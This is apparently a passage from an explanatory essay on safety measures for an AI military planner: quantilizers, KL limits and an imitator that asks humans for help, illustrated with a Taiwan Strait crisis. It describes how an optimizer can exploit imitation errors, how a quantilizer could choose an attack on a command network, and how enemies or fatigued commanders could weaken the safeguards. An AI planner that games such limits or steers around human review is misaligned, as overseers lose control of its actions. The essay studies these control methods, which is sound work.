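This order suits a planner with plenty of human examples. At q = 0.01, the hopping robot still had about 38 runs to learn from. In the Taiwan Strait game, the top tenth of the 48 expert teams would be only five, and a clone trained on five plans would make many more errors than one trained on all 48. A developer would trade errors that an optimizer exploits for a larger number of ordinary errors.

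Another option is to prompt the model to imitate better planners. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers telling a language model that it is an extremely capable and good person. This should produce work at the top of the human range, but it also raises the chance of serious harm, as when a brilliant biologist invents something that makes pandemics more likely. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a model with a well-chosen prompt, and that the computing power would probably be better used for a larger model.

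The mathematics partly supports that conclusion. If the model imitated planners perfectly, asking for a plan by one of the ablest tenth would make any given plan at most ten times as probable, by Bayes' rule. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same limit. The prompt may even select better plans, because able officers care about things that the proxy score omits. But no real language model imitates planners perfectly, and the words "extremely capable" may lead it to imitate a fictional genius from a thriller. A quantilizer's limit does not depend on how the model interprets such words.

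A commenter on the post describes a way to combine the two ideas. If the training data includes a score for each human attempt, a developer can train the model on both attempts and scores, then ask for an attempt with a score in the top 5%. The model learns from every attempt, including the bad ones. However, it is still predicting what a top-scoring plan looks like, and in a new crisis that prediction could be wrong.

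Neither a quantilizer nor a KL limit works if the model can't do the task in a human way. Suppose a person and a program can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the program uses a method no person would. A model trained to imitate how the person fills in the grid will usually get it wrong. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves the puzzle at most once in 1,000. A planner with a KL limit of 9.2 nats could solve it every time, but nothing would make it solve the puzzle as a person does. An AI planner could be in the same position if it can find good plans by simulation but can't follow a staff's reasoning. It would then have to choose between bad imitations of human plans and good plans that lack the protection that human habits provide.

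### An imitator that leaves gaps for people to fill

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human to decide.

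Suppose that three models of the officers are still plausible in the strait crisis, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Plan | Model A (50%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep mines | 60% | 50% | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Escort convoys | 40% | 49% | 50% | 44.7% | 40% |
| Disable the command network | 0% | 1% | 20% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Ask a human | – | – | – | – | 30% |

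An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could attack the command network 43% of the time. A quantilizer that used the lowest values instead would never attack it, because model A assigns the attack zero probability.

If the true description of the officers is among the plausible models, the lowest probability those models give a plan can't exceed the officers' true probability of choosing it. Cohen and colleagues prove that any policy within a KL limit of this imitator is therefore within the same limit of the officers. The same inequality gives a result for the quantilizer. If it takes the top-ranked plans until their lowest values add up to q, and defers to a human with any remaining probability, it chooses each plan with at most 1/q times the probability that the officers would. The original quantilizer bound then holds with k = 1. The quantilizer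 also defers less often than the imitator does. In the example, sweeping mines alone fills the top tenth, so it would never defer.

The guarantee depends on a setting, α, that determines how implausible a model must become before the system drops it. To keep the risk of ever dropping the true model below 1%, α must be less than 0.01 times that model's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million, so even a very improbable model could block a plan. Raising α to 0.25 in the example would drop model C and cut the requests from 30% to 10%. But if model C were the true one, the imitator would overstate how often officers sweep mines.

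The system should ask less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite total, however long it runs. This still permits on the order of 100 questions in the first 1,000 decisions, ignoring constants that may be large. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also limits the KL divergence of the imitator from the demonstrator, the direction that ordinary training leaves unlimited. But that limit includes a factor of 1/α, so if α were one in 100 million, the limit would exceed 100 million nats.

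Nobody has built a practical version. The exact method requires far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues say that no leading language model works this way. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Ten models trained on the same novels, manuals and few dozen wargames would probably share many of their mistakes.

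Requests for help also become more likely as plans get longer. If the models agree on 99% of the probability at each token, the chance of writing a 1,000-token plan without a request for help is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. To avoid this, the models would have to compare the decisions in a plan, not its wording, so somebody would first have to define what counts as a decision.

Cohen and colleagues also accept that the method limits what a very capable AI system could achieve. A reader on the discussion page objects that the scheme stops working once you want the system to do something you couldn't do yourself. This limit matters less for a planner meant to choose among plans that a staff might have written.

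### Asking for help in wartime

The system would need plans from staff officers most often in new situations, when the officers have the least time to write them. An intercontinental missile, for example, arrives about half an hour after launch. The officers would have to write a plan from scratch in that time, which is the work the planner was meant to do for them, and they may be out of practice.

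Somebody must also decide what happens if no answer comes. Holding fire and carrying on with the last approved plan are both decisions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an unfinished course of action could be given a value of zero, which would encourage the optimizer to act by itself whenever its limit allows. It would then tend to avoid any course of action that it predicted would require help. That might steer it away from an unfamiliar attack, but it would be just as likely to avoid an unfamiliar peace proposal.

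An enemy who learned how the system worked could create strange situations to slow it down. Commanders who grew tired of the questions could raise α, which would weaken the guarantee even though the plans might look no different. A single exhausted officer answering the questions may choose something that few colleagues would, while the cost bound assumes a whole population of planners. The method only keeps the planner from doing what its demonstrators would never do, so it gives no protection against a plan like SIOP-62, which officers wrote.

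Most of these problems are smaller in peacetime. Organizers could run an approximate version of the planner on thousands of invented crises, find the ones where its models disagree most, and give those to several staffs as exercises. Each staff's answer would add a human decision for a situation missing from the records. Staffs could not cover every surprise, but they could rehearse some, such as the loss of a satellite.
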